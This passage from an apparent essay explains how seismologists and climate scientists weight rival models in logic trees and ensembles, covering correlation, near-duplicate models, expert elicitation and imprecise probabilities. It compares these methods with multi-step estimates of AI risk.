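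The US national hazard model deals with this by adding branches. For each of the five models, the 2014 version includes one copy with stronger shaking and one with weaker shaking. Each copy differs from its original by a factor of exp(0.4 × √(n/N)), where N is the number of earthquakes behind the model at a similar magnitude and distance, and n is the number with magnitude 7 or more at less than 10 km, usually the scarcest kind. The factor is 1.49 for the scarcest kind and 1.22 for a kind with four times as many earthquakes. Douglas finds it reasonable that the factor shrinks as data accumulate, but calls the starting value arbitrary. A model based on one very large nearby earthquake gets the same factor of 1.49 as a model based on hundreds of them.

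The backbone approach can replace the whole set of published models. The analyst picks one good model, the backbone, and makes the other branches by scaling its predictions up and down. *Modelling seismic ground motion and its uncertainty in different tectonic contexts* (Weatherill, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team did this for the 2020 European hazard model. They took a model fitted to a database of more than 20,000 recordings and measured how far individual regions depart from it. Regions differ in how energetic their earthquakes are for a given magnitude, and in how quickly shaking fades with distance. The team described each kind of difference with a bell curve and approximated the curve with a few branches. A standard three-branch method puts two thirds of the weight on the centre and one sixth on each of two points 1.73 standard deviations above and below it, which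 reproduces the curve's mean and standard deviation.

With this approach, the weights instead refer to possible values of a single unknown quantity, the region's true departure from the backbone. Exactly one value is right, and the branches can span the plausible range. Weatherill and colleagues say that the branches therefore meet the requirement to be exclusive and exhaustive. The approach also prevents near-copies of a model from gaining extra weight, because another published model changes the branches or their weights only if it provides new data or a good reason to widen the range.

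In parts of Europe with many recordings, the team shifted the curve for fading to fit them and made it narrower. They kept the full spread seen across regions for areas with few recordings. They didn't adjust the curve for earthquake energy in this way, because many regions had recorded only a few earthquakes or a single sequence of them.

The scaling factors can reintroduce double counting. An earlier design by Douglas had 27 branches, from three choices each for fading, energy and statistical error in the backbone. Weatherill and colleagues dropped the last set because the regional differences already contain most of that error. They used the larger of the statistical error and the regional variation in energy.

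The approach still assumes that places without recordings resemble some of the places with them. The team didn't trust this assumption around the Baltic, where the crust is older, colder and thicker than in the rest of Europe, so they borrowed models from eastern North America. Further west, they changed their minds partway through and assumed that shaking fades more slowly over a large area, based partly on new data and partly on the age of the rocks. They decided not to extend this change further, and write that they "cannot say whether this was right or wrong".

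Every branch also has the backbone's shape. If the backbone incorrectly predicts how shaking grows near a very large earthquake, scaling the whole prediction up or down won't correct it. New Zealand's 2022 model reduces this risk by scaling each of several backbones, but this requires more branches.

### Should every zone make the same choice?

A logic tree must also specify which choices go together. In OpenQuake, a set of branches can apply to all the earthquake sources or only to some. If one set covers ten zones, each path through the tree uses the same branch in all ten. If every zone has its own set, the tree contains every combination of branches across the zones.

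Suppose each of ten zones produces either 0.5 or 1.5 earthquakes per century, with equal weight on each rate. If the rates are all high or all low together, the total is either 15 or 5 per century, but if they are independent, the total is usually close to 10 because high and low zones mostly cancel.

| | Zones move together | Zones are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paths through the tree | 2 | 1,024 |
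| Mean total per century | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the total | 5 | 1.6 |
| 85th percentile of the total | 15 | 12 |

The 1.6 comes from adding variances. Each zone is always 0.5 away from its mean, so its variance is 0.25. The variances of ten independent zones add up to 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is about 1.6. The mean is 10 in both columns because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, however the parts are related.

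Unlike the mean of a sum, the mean of a product depends on how its terms are correlated. In the example of the hard world and the easy world, the expected number of stages that happen is 2 out of 4 whether or not the stages share a cause. But the chance that all four happen is 6.25% if they are independent and 32.8% if they share the cause. A seismologist who misjudges the correlation between zones will still report the correct mean total, with the wrong range around it, but someone who makes the same mistake with a staged AI-risk argument will report the wrong probability.

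Seismic hazard calculations also involve multiplication. Suppose a fault has either 0.5 or 1.5 earthquakes per century, and each earthquake has either a 20% or a 60% chance of causing damage, with equal weight on the two values in each case. If the rate and the chance of damage are independent, the mean is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 damaging earthquakes per century. The mean is 0.5 if the higher rate always goes with the higher chance of damage, and 0.3 if it always goes with the lower chance.

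High estimates of the earthquake rate could plausibly go with low estimates of ground motion, because the same magnitude errors can affect both. Seismologists estimate the size of many smaller European earthquakes by converting from local magnitude scales, and Weatherill and colleagues warn that regional errors in the conversion can affect ground-motion models. If a region's magnitudes are too high, its catalogue contains too many "magnitude 6" earthquakes, but the recorded shaking looks weak for that magnitude, so the two errors partly cancel. A tree that treats the earthquake rate and the ground motion as separate branch points will also include paths on which the errors reinforce each other.

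Which choices to tie together depends on the source of the uncertainty. Doubt about how to read old records affects every zone that relies on them, while doubt about how fast one fault is slipping may affect only that fault. Practical limits also matter. In Italy's newest hazard model, the largest possible magnitude has a lower and a higher estimate in 17 of 18 areas. Choosing between them separately in each area would take more than 100,000 branches. One of the models used in it covers this choice and two others in only eight branches, so the estimates can't be varied separately in each area.

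Real correlations usually lie between the extremes. If every pair of the ten zones has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total is 2.2, and at 0.5 it is 3.7. Lacour and Abrahamson's earlier method assumed that if a ground-motion model predicts too little shaking for one earthquake size and distance, it does so for all of them. In *Efficient Propagation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, they replaced this assumption with partial correlations calculated from the models. The calculation took about five times as long, and the results for the NGA-West2 models hardly changed. They conclude that assuming full correlation may be good enough for many studies.

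That is reassuring about correlation between a model's errors for different earthquakes, but not about errors that the models share. Lacour and Abrahamson measured correlation from the differences between models, and a mistake common to all five produces no differences.

### Getting experts to agree on weights

Experts set the weights when data can't settle them. Large studies mostly follow rules from 1997 by a US committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). As Zanetti summarises the procedure, a technical integrator reviews the literature and selects the models, and then a panel of experts evaluates them. Scientists may argue for their own models as proponents and judge other people's as evaluators, but these are separate roles. The integrator then turns the panel's judgments into weights and takes responsibility for the result.

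The rules describe several kinds of consensus and require only the weaker ones. The experts have to agree that the final distribution represents them as a group, or that it represents the wider scientific community, but they don't have to agree on which model is right or even hold the same probabilities. The committee wrote that the study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the community would reach if it did the study. By 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was referring to technically *defensible* interpretations, which sounds less like a survey of opinion.

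SSHAC makes it harder for one analyst's favourite model to dominate and makes experts look for views they don't hold. In South Africa, Bommer and colleagues used the process for a possible nuclear site at Thyspunt, in a region with no recordings of strong shaking. Douglas describes how they scaled three existing ground-motion models using four branches. They included one branch for weaker earthquakes than usual, because the crust there is being stretched, and two for stronger earthquakes, because the area is part of a stable continent. The fourth branch was for no change.

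But a distribution that fairly represents a community may not match any one person's credence, and experts who have learned from the same recordings can share the same mistake. The result also depends on how the integrator combines opinions, as it did with Aida and Bjorn. If one expert is certain of the low value at both forks for the fault above, and another is certain of the high value at both, averaging their weights at each fork gives 0.4 damaging earthquakes per century, while averaging their final answers gives 0.5.

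An expert's weights can also be inconsistent, because the weight given to a model tends to depend on how many branches the form lists. Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, built a computer tool to reduce this problem. The tool shows the expert a few models at a time, chosen to make the answer as informative as possible, and the expert gives only their relative weights. The tool then finds the set of weights for all the models that best fits the answers.

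For example, an expert might give A twice the weight of B, and B twice the weight of C. A should then have four times the weight of C, which gives weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. But if the expert says A deserves only twice the weight of C, no set of weights fits all three answers. Spreading the discrepancy evenly gives about 49%, 31% and 20%. Runge and Scherbaum's tool also reports how much the answers conflicted, so that users can judge how reliable the weights are.

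This test can miss near-copies. If B and C are almost the same model, an expert may judge A, B and C equally good in every comparison. Those answers are perfectly consistent, but they give B and C together two thirds of the weight. To find the problem, someone would have to ask the expert how A compares with B and C combined.

### Scoring the branches against data

The Italian hazard model, MPS19, combines expert judgment with tests. Meletti, Marzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *The new Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)*, used 11 models of how often earthquakes happen across the country. Separate teams built them independently on purpose, so that nobody would adjust a model towards the consensus. Each model had to pass tests against the earthquake catalogue of past centuries. It then received a weight

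W = W1 × W2 / C,

where W1 is its score in the tests, W2 is its weight from a panel of experts, and C makes the final weights sum to 1. Five of the 11 show how this works:

| Model | Test score (W1) | Expert weight (W2) | Final weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MA4, based on zones | 0.114 | 0.224 | 0.25 |
| MS1, based on smoothed past earthquakes | 0.114 | 0.219 | 0.24 |
| MA1, based on zones | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.13 |
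| MS2, based on smoothed past earthquakes | 0.144 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| MG1, based on satellite measurements of ground movement | 0.030 | 0.053 | 0.01 |

The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, which multiplies a prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. In place of that second probability, MPS19 uses a different kind of score. For the ground-motion models, the team ranked the candidates on several measures, awarded points for each rank, and used each finalist's share of the points as its test score, W1. Points based on rank show which model did better but not by how much. The top three models earned 93, 82 and 75 points, so their test scores were 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Zanetti notes that seismologists can update weights with Bayes' theorem but rarely do.

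Bayes' theorem can give far more lopsided weights. If one model gives every recording a probability just 5% higher than its rival does, then after 100 independent recordings the evidence favours it by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 to 1. But recordings aren't independent, since an unusually violent earthquake produces strong shaking at every station nearby. A hundred recordings of one earthquake may provide little more information about the average earthquake than a handful would. Mak, Clements and Schorlemmer showed that a score that ignores this correlation can give incorrect results, and proposed one that accounts for it.

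Meletti and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models on past data to which some had already been fitted, which gave an advantage to models that fit the past too closely. The two satellite-based models hardly use the earthquake catalogue, so they probably scored too low. The experts gave these two a combined 9% of the weight, and multiplying by the test scores cut that to between 2% and 3%. This makes the overlap problem worse, because the method favours models that share data and nearly removes the two that add independent information.

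The way the team handled failed models also reduces the variety among branches. If a model failed the tests in one of seven areas, the team replaced its earthquake rate there with the weighted average of the models that had passed. This keeps an implausible rate out of the map, but a branch with an averaged rate adds little to the range of views.

### Treating the branches as a sample

Marzocchi and colleagues treat the branches as a sample of reasonable estimates and use it to infer the whole distribution of such estimates, much as a pollster uses a sample to infer the views of a population. They call this approach ensemble modelling, and MPS19 uses it.

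Analysts usually fit a beta distribution to the yearly chance of damaging shaking. This is a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that can match any achievable mean and variance, and the branch weights only help set those two values. In the two-model tree, whose branches gave 1% and 3%, the mean is 1.8% and the standard deviation is 0.98%. The beta distribution with those values gives about a 12% chance that the true figure is above 3%, which neither branch allows for.

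Marzocchi and colleagues say that a tree with 15 branches leaves about a 13% chance that the truth lies outside the range of its results. This follows if the results are independent draws from one distribution and the truth is like one more draw from it. The 15 results divide the line into 16 intervals, the truth is equally likely to fall in any of them, and two of the 16 are outside the range. But the 15 paths in their Italian example combine only five earthquake models with three ground-motion models, so they aren't independent. If they were equivalent to only three independent draws, the truth would fall outside the range half the time.

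Marzocchi and colleagues accept that the weights must account for strong correlation between models, or the inferred distribution will be biased. They think testing can reveal this mistake. If the frequency of strong shaking turns out to lie outside the distribution, the scientists have discovered an "unknown unknown", something none of their models allowed for.

They also argue that testing only the mean can reject a good model. Suppose 100 well-separated stations each have a 10% mean chance of strong shaking over some period. If the chance were 10% everywhere and the stations were independent, 18 or more would record strong shaking only about 1% of the time, so a count of 18 would be strong evidence against the model. But if the branches range from 5% to 20%, and the same branch is correct at every station, a count of 18 is unsurprising. However, a wide distribution is hard to refute, so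 vague models pass more easily than precise ones.

The analyst must still choose the shape of the curve, which the data can't determine. For Redding, California, the results from the state's logic tree fall into two clusters. Marzocchi and colleagues would keep both peaks if the models fairly represent what scientists might think, and fill the gap between them if the models cover only two extremes.

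### Ranking estimates by confidence

Zanetti would keep such a gap, and he uses MPS19 to explain why. Its 11 models give averages of about 4 to 8 earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more per year in Italy, with a weighted average of about 5.7. The experts' two favourites, MS1 and MA4, give about 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti thinks a panel split between those two models should report high confidence that the rate is near one of those figures, and less confidence in values far from both. It shouldn't report 5.7, or a smooth curve centred there, if nobody finds that value especially believable.

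This proposal ranks estimates, whereas a logic tree weights models. Experts see the models' results and judge the final quantity directly, so they can notice when weights that look sensible lead to an answer they don't believe. A decision maker then chooses how much confidence the decision requires. Someone building garden sheds might accept a narrow range held with modest confidence, while the designer of a nuclear power station would want a wider range held with high confidence.

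The Italian numbers don't fully support his example. The experts gave MS1 and MA4 only 44% of the weight together, so high confidence that one of the two is right needs some further reason, such as several other models giving similar figures. Whether the values between theirs are unlikely also depends on why the two models differ. They may be if the models differ over whether certain faults are active. But if two teams smoothed the same catalogue slightly differently, a third team could easily get a value in between.

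Overlap also remains a problem. Zanetti suggests that when the ranges from two models intersect, the values in the intersection are more robust. That is reasonable for independent models, but the ranges from near-copies will intersect whether the models are right or wrong.

### Have later earthquakes borne the trees out?

To avoid a long wait for new data, Douglas imagined a 1981 study that gave equal weight to three ground-motion models available at the time. He compared its branches with recordings from 1981 to 2011, grouped by magnitude and distance. The spread of the three models roughly matched the uncertainty in the average recorded shaking. The top branch was about right, and the bottom one was somewhat too low. The result is encouraging because the models were crude and nobody had deliberately widened the tree. But the test covered only one measure of shaking, treated all regions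 as alike, and included few very large earthquakes.

It also tested only half of a hazard map, which needs earthquake rates as well. Meletti and colleagues tested the complete Italian model against 30 years of instrument recordings and centuries of reports of damage at 27 places. The model passed both tests overall, although it did not match the damage reports at some places. The team calls this a consistency check rather than a validation, because most of the evidence had already been used in some way to build the model.

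Passing such a test is weak evidence. A level of shaking with a 10% chance in 50 years has about a 6% chance in 30, so among 50 independent stations about three should exceed it. If the true chance were twice as high, about six should exceed it, and chance variation could easily hide the difference. The Italian team therefore also tested a lower level of shaking, which more stations should exceed, and chose stations at least 30 km apart to reduce the correlation between them.

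The 2020 European seismic hazard model became public in May 2022. *The 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model* (Danciu, Giardini and colleagues, 2024), an overview, calls it the most up-to-date assessment for the region. *Testing the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model (ESHM20) against observations from Romania* (Manea, Danciu and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with that country's records and describes this sort of testing as an emerging research topic.

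Seismologists are moving from models that treat all sites in a broad region alike to models with separate adjustments for each location. New recordings can then narrow the range of branches for one place without changing the branches elsewhere. Lacour and Abrahamson looked for faster methods because these newer models need many more branches. In February 2023, two major earthquakes in eastern Türkiye produced hundreds of recordings, many from within 30 km of the ruptured faults. Weatherill and colleagues think even these recordings won't be enough to settle how shaking grows with magnitude in the largest earthquakes.

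## How do climate scientists weight models and scenarios?

Logic trees with explicit weights are rarer in climate science than in seismology. Engineers use them mainly to estimate coastal flooding. Wang, Stapleton and Leone (2019), in *Assessment of Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Storm Surge Hazard Assessment*, present one for hurricane storm surge. Its forks include how often storms arrive, which probability model describes them, and how much the sea will have risen. The branch weights sum to 1, and the tree yields a mean hazard curve like an earthquake study's. The probabilities of the six sea-level scenarios, from "low" to "extreme", depend on future greenhouse gas emissions. Wang and colleagues assume a single moderate emissions pathway, so the calculation leaves out uncertainty about emissions.

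*Probabilistic Sea Level Rise Hazard Analysis* combines several emissions scenarios and many models into the probability that the sea will pass a given level at a given place. The method's name and structure come from seismic hazard analysis. *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (2017), which studies a ring of levees in New Orleans, instead calculates a separate probability distribution for each of 18 sets of assumptions about emissions, sea-level rise, storm surges and Antarctic ice. The result resembles a logic tree with 18 paths and no weights.

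Global projections mostly leave the emissions pathways unweighted too. Scientists report separate results for each pathway from an ensemble, which is a collection of simulations from different climate models. They can't avoid weighting the models, though, because treating them all alike gives them equal weights.

### When models share code

Most of these simulations come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments. Scientists usually give each model equal weight. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this "model democracy" rests on false assumptions. Few groups have the resources to develop every component of a climate model, so many borrow large parts of each other's code. Some models also match the real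 climate much worse than others. Some simulate almost no September Arctic sea ice today, while others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now.

Their formula gives less weight to models that fit observations badly and to models that resemble other models:

```
            exp( -D_i² / σ_D² )
w_i  ∝  ------------------------------
         1 + Σ exp( -S_ij² / σ_S² )
            j≠i
```

Here D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how sensitive the weight is to each distance. The scientists then divide each weight by the total so that the weights sum to 1.

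Suppose models A and B are identical, C is unlike either, and all three fit the observations equally well. The numerator is then the same for all of them. The denominator is 1 for C, which has no close neighbours, and 2 for A and for B, because an exact copy is at distance zero and exp(0) = 1. The weights are therefore in the ratio ½ : ½ : 1, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 when scaled to sum to 1. Equal weights would have given A and B two thirds of the total between them. If another copy of A is added, the three identical models get one sixth each and C still gets 0.5.

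The penalty shrinks smoothly as models become less alike. If the distance between A and B is half of σ_S, the bottom of the fraction is 1.78 for each, and the weights become 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. The top of the fraction can have a much larger effect. If two models are equally independent, one at a distance of 2σ_D from the observations gets a twentieth of the weight of one at σ_D.

This would have prevented the three near-copies in the earlier earthquake example from taking 75% of the weight. But the formula measures similarity by comparing the models' output, so it can't distinguish copying from independent agreement. Two teams that work separately and both get the climate right will produce similar output, and both will lose weight. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this but think it matters little in their case because the models are much further from the observations than duplicates are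 from one another.

There is no objective way to choose σ_D either. If it is very large, all models get about the same weight, and if it is very small, a few models get nearly all the weight. To choose a value, Knutti and colleagues treated one model as the real world, used its simulated past to weight the others, and checked whether its simulated future fell inside the range predicted by the weighted models. They repeated this with each model in turn. A 90% range should contain the simulated future about 90% of the time, which required a σ_D of at least 0.37. Using only one model from each institution raised this minimum to 0.57 and would have made the ranges about 20% wider.

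With a σ_D of 0.37, the weighted models show the Arctic nearly free of September ice by 2100 under moderate emissions, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range is too wide to support any conclusion. A test that treats one model as the real world can't detect a mistake that all the models share, because that model contains the same mistake.

### Warming projections go down, then up

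In 2020 Lukas Brunner and colleagues weighted the latest generation of models, CMIP6, by performance and independence. Some of the models that project the most warming had reproduced past temperatures poorly, so they received less weight. On the highest emissions pathway, the weighting lowered average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C above the 1995–2014 level. There is good reason to weight models by their past warming, since *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that a CMIP6 model's warming trend from 1970 to 2014 correlates well with the warming it projects.

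A more recent study moved the projection in the opposite direction. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, fitted a straight line to each of 37 CMIP6 models, relating its temperatures to the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. They then compared the lines with the temperatures observed from 2016 to 2024 and gave each model a weight proportional to

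(average squared error)^(−n/2),

where n is the number of years, in this case 9. A model whose typical error is 10% smaller than another's gets about 2.6 times the weight. The best-fitting model got 11% of the total, and seven models got almost nothing.

The weighted estimate is 0.58°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.45°C in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Combined with a forecast of emissions, the weighted estimate gives median warming of 2.67°C by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.12°C to 3.34°C. The IPCC's figure gives 2.39°C with the same emissions. Jiang and colleagues report that their projections are higher than those of the unweighted CMIP6 models, whereas Brunner's weighting lowered the projected warming.

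Both studies weight models by how well they fit observations, but nine years of global temperature is a much narrower test than several decades of records. Natural swings in the climate can easily make one model look better than another over such a short period. Jiang and colleagues did check their method by reconstructing temperatures from 1961 to 2014, and most of the observations fell within the ranges it produced. They also made forecasts from several recent starting years, but these extended only to 2024, so they provide little evidence of how well the method predicts temperatures in 2100.

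*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that rankings of climate models change considerably from one variable to another, and that scientists still don't agree on a general way to use observations of the present climate to constrain projections. Weighting has shown promise for particular uses. The IPCC has used observations to narrow its ranges for global temperature and sea level, but ranges for rainfall and extreme weather remain much harder to narrow.

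### Are these weights probabilities?

Jiang and colleagues call their weights posterior model probabilities, meaning the probability of each model given the data. Taking this literally means believing that exactly one of the 37 models is true. They also start by treating all 37 as equally probable, which brings back the problem of near-copies. They count several runs of the same model as one, but they list EC-Earth3 and EC-Earth3-Veg separately, as well as two versions of the Norwegian model NorESM2.

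Like some seismologists, Knutti and colleagues think the best model depends on the question, so they might give a model a high weight for Arctic ice and a low one for rain in India. Their weights express how much influence a model should have on a particular answer, and they don't claim that these weights are probabilities.

The *output* of such an ensemble may still be usable as a probability. If its 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time, a forecaster can reasonably bet on them without saying what any single weight means. The tests with simulated worlds are meant to show this. They need many cases to score, which climate scientists can at least simulate, but nobody has a set of simulated civilisations in which to check a forecast of losing control to AI.

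### Emissions pathways without probabilities

Future emissions depend on population, technology and politics. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say how probable any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the next year that policymakers need to know how likely an outcome is as well as how bad it would be, and that if experts don't estimate the probabilities, users will make their own guesses.

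Those guesses could go wrong if people treat every pathway as equally likely. The IPCC's 2021 report relied mainly on five pathways, and in two of them the best estimate of warming passes 3°C by the end of the century. Someone who gave the five equal weight would put the chance of this at 40%. If the modellers had added one more low-emissions pathway, the same person would put it at 33%. Choosing 50% for every stage of an argument is the same mistake, because the answer then depends only on the number of stages.

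Two of the scenario writers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that nothing comparable exists for the future of society. The expert panel of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still took a similar view in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Projections* (2024), saying that nobody has an objective method for specifying future emissions because social science can't predict the developments that drive them.

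If this argument ruled out any probability for emissions scenarios, it would also rule out the weights that expert panels give earthquake models, which have no objective method behind them either. A credence doesn't need one. A better reason to leave the scenarios without probabilities is that people choose how much to emit. A government deciding whether to tax carbon wants to know what will happen with and without the tax. It gains little from a forecast of its own decision, and a forecast that it will probably fail might make it less inclined to try. But a town planning a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions. It has to plan around other people's choices, so it needs to know how likely each pathway is.

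The EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, argued in 2025 that investors also need probabilities for climate scenarios, because an asset's price is an expected value and can't be calculated from scenarios without them. People can use decades or centuries of market history to judge how extreme an ordinary financial scenario is, but they have no comparable history for climate.

Researchers have supplied the missing probabilities in several ways. In 2000, New and Hulme, in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, included emissions among the uncertain inputs to a simulation. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* keeps the standard scenarios and estimates their relative likelihoods by comparing the emissions each would require with those in probabilistic economic simulations. As with rival earthquake models, each number is best read as the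 probability that the world will resemble that scenario more than the others.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by forecasting from 1,000 emissions paths instead of the standard scenarios. They generate the paths with a statistical model of population, income per person, and carbon emitted per unit of income. Because the paths can fall anywhere in a continuous range, the forecast doesn't depend on treating a handful of scenarios as exhaustive.

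Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute started from 5,905 published estimates of the economic damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide. They inferred from these what climate policies economists would recommend, then adjusted for governments' tendency to do less. They report median warming of around 2.7°C by 2100, which nearly matches the 2.67°C from Jiang and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because Jiang and colleagues' emissions forecast would have given 2.39°C with the IPCC's estimate of how strongly the climate responds.

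Adding probabilities can also change which source of uncertainty looks largest. ONR's panel says that emissions pathways are the main source of uncertainty about global temperature over many decades. Jiang and colleagues attribute only 36% of the variance in their forecast for 2100 to emissions, and 43% to how strongly the climate responds. Part of the reason is probably that a set of unweighted scenarios gives extreme emissions as much prominence as moderate ones, while a probability distribution gives the extremes very little weight.

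### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC uses two scales for uncertainty. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how much the experts agree. Zanetti notes that the IPCC, in its guidance, warns authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

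It would be a mistake to translate "medium confidence" into 50% and multiply it by a likelihood of 90% to get 45%, because the 90% is about the climate and "medium" is about the support for that figure. A forecaster can assign a probability of 50% both to a coin landing heads and to a team winning a match in an unfamiliar sport, but an afternoon of research could substantially change only the second figure. Zanetti's confidence rankings develop this idea. Carlsmith instead included his doubts about his whole framework in the probabilities of his premises, where readers can't separate them out.

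Separating likelihood from confidence may not help someone who must act, because it leaves open what to do with a high probability held with low confidence. The likelihood phrases also give very wide ranges when combined. If six statements are each "likely" (66–100%) given the ones before, their joint probability could be anywhere from 8% (0.66⁶) to 100%.

The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales are hard to apply to Antarctic ice. In 2013 the IPCC projected that the sea would "likely" rise by 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100 under high emissions. That left up to a one-in-three chance of a rise outside the range, and the IPCC didn't say how much of that chance was for a higher rise. *Changing impacts of Alaska-Aleutian subduction zone tsunamis in California* describes a later model that included the collapse of tall ice cliffs and showed Antarctica alone adding more than 1.5 m. In its 2021 report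 the IPCC gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 m for very high emissions. It said separately, with low confidence, that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 m, but it didn't give a probability for one.

A city planner has to do something with the 2 m. *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) offers a formula:

effective probability = β × (the projected distribution) + (1 − β) × (the worst case),

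where β is the planner's confidence in the projection, from 0 to 1. The worst case is a rise that the projection itself gives only a 0.1% chance of exceeding. If β is 0.95, the planner treats the worst case as having a chance of about 5%, some 50 times as high. The result obeys the rules of probability, but it is a credence only if the planner really thinks there is a 5% chance of the worst case. Otherwise β measures caution.

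The planner can also try every probability and see whether the result changes. Scientists disagree about how likely a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet is, so *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) varies that probability from 0 to 1 and calculates how often Manhattan would flood. If Antarctica can add no more than half a metre to sea level, floods that now have a 1% chance each year would happen about once in five years, whatever the probability of collapse. If it can add a metre, how often they happen depends on that probability.

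*Characterizing the deep uncertainties surrounding coastal flood hazard projections* (Ruckert, Srikrishnan and Keller, 2019) traces most of the disagreement between published flood projections for Norfolk, Virginia, to assumptions about ice sheets. A city that adopts just one projection may be overconfident and underestimate its risk.

### Ranges for tipping points

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) is the climate study most like a multi-step AI risk estimate. It reports experts' answers about tipping points, at which a small amount of extra warming causes a very large change. The five it covers are melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions in the Pacific, and a near-shutdown of the Atlantic currents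 that carry heat north.

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire that defined each event by its final state. For the Amazon, at least half the present forest had to turn into savannah, grassland or a drier kind of forest. Because ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, the experts estimated the chance that each change would be *triggered* by 2200, meaning that it would have begun or become inevitable. They gave separate estimates for warming of less than 2°C, 2–4°C and more than 4°C above the temperature in 2000. Separating the estimates by amount of warming removes the most obvious common cause from the comparison.

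Nine experts declined to give any probabilities. The other 43 gave a lower and an upper probability for each event they felt able to judge. Kriegler and colleagues interpret these as betting prices. Someone whose range is 20% to 60% will buy a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens for up to $20, will sell it for $60 or more, and won't trade at prices in between. Someone whose range is 0% to 100% will refuse every bet.

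They stress that such a range is not a probability distribution over probabilities. Someone with that kind of distribution would bet according to its mean, just as if they had a single credence. Someone with a range behaves differently, because they turn down some bets altogether. The weakness of this approach is that people often can't avoid betting. For example, a government that spends nothing on protecting the Amazon because the probability is too vague has still made a decision.

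Many of the ranges were very wide, and a third covered at least half the scale. Experts could also raise a concern without committing to it, by giving a lower probability of zero and an upper one above zero. This helps counter the tendency to give an event some probability merely because it appears on a questionnaire. The lower probability was zero in 71% of answers about low warming, compared with 10% for high warming.

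Kriegler and colleagues then calculated the chance that at least one of the five events occurs. This depends on how often the events happen together, so they asked the experts by what factor one event would change the probability of another. If an expert gives an event a probability of 10% to 30% and thinks an earlier event would multiply it by between 1 and 2, the new range is 10% to 60%. For 12 of the 20 pairings, most of the experts who answered saw some effect, and in 7 of those the majority thought the earlier event would make the later one more likely.

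These factors describe how one event affects another, so they can miss a common cause, such as a climate that is more fragile than expected. Shared fragility makes the events tend to happen together, which lowers the chance that at least one happens. Kriegler and colleagues say that using answers about cause and effect in the calculation required some care.

They also had to combine the experts' probabilities, and they didn't trust equal weights to represent ignorance about which expert was best. So they repeated the calculation, letting each expert's weight vary between zero and double the equal share, and chose the weights that made the lower bound as low as possible. For example, if four experts give lower probabilities of 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%, equal weights give an average of 25%. The lowest possible average is 5%, with half the weight on each of the two lowest experts.

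| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower bound on at least one event, equal weights | Lower bound, free weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were useless because one was 86% and the rest were about 100%. But for warming beyond 2°C, even the lower bounds on the experts' probabilities were well above the few percent that economic models of the time assigned to climate catastrophes. The experts had volunteered, so people who worry about tipping points may have been overrepresented.

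Later studies have mostly gone back to reporting a single figure. In 2024, *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* ran a simplified model of four of these tipping points with 11,000 combinations of settings for their thresholds, speeds and interactions. It defines the risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one tips. The model now includes the interactions, but the percentage is a probability only if the mix of settings reflects how likely each combination is. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* found that the calculated chance of passing a threshold changed with the shape of the distribution assumed for that threshold, and nobody knows the correct shape.

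### Leaving the last multiplication undone

Carlsmith's low and high guesses for his premises gave overall estimates of about 0.1% and 40%. Kriegler and colleagues would have published those two numbers and perhaps emphasised the lower one. Carlsmith also reports a central estimate of 5%, which requires him to choose a single value within each premise's range.

He also puts probabilities on human choices. His 80% for Incentives and his allowance for how the world reacts to warning shots are forecasts of what companies and governments will do. An IPCC report would treat most such choices as conditions, and give one risk for a world that regulates AI strictly and another for a world that doesn't. For the invented Disempowerment tree, the report would include the 30% probability under gradual growth in AI capabilities and the 70% probability under rapid growth, but not the weights of 0.75 and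 0.25 that combine them into 40%.

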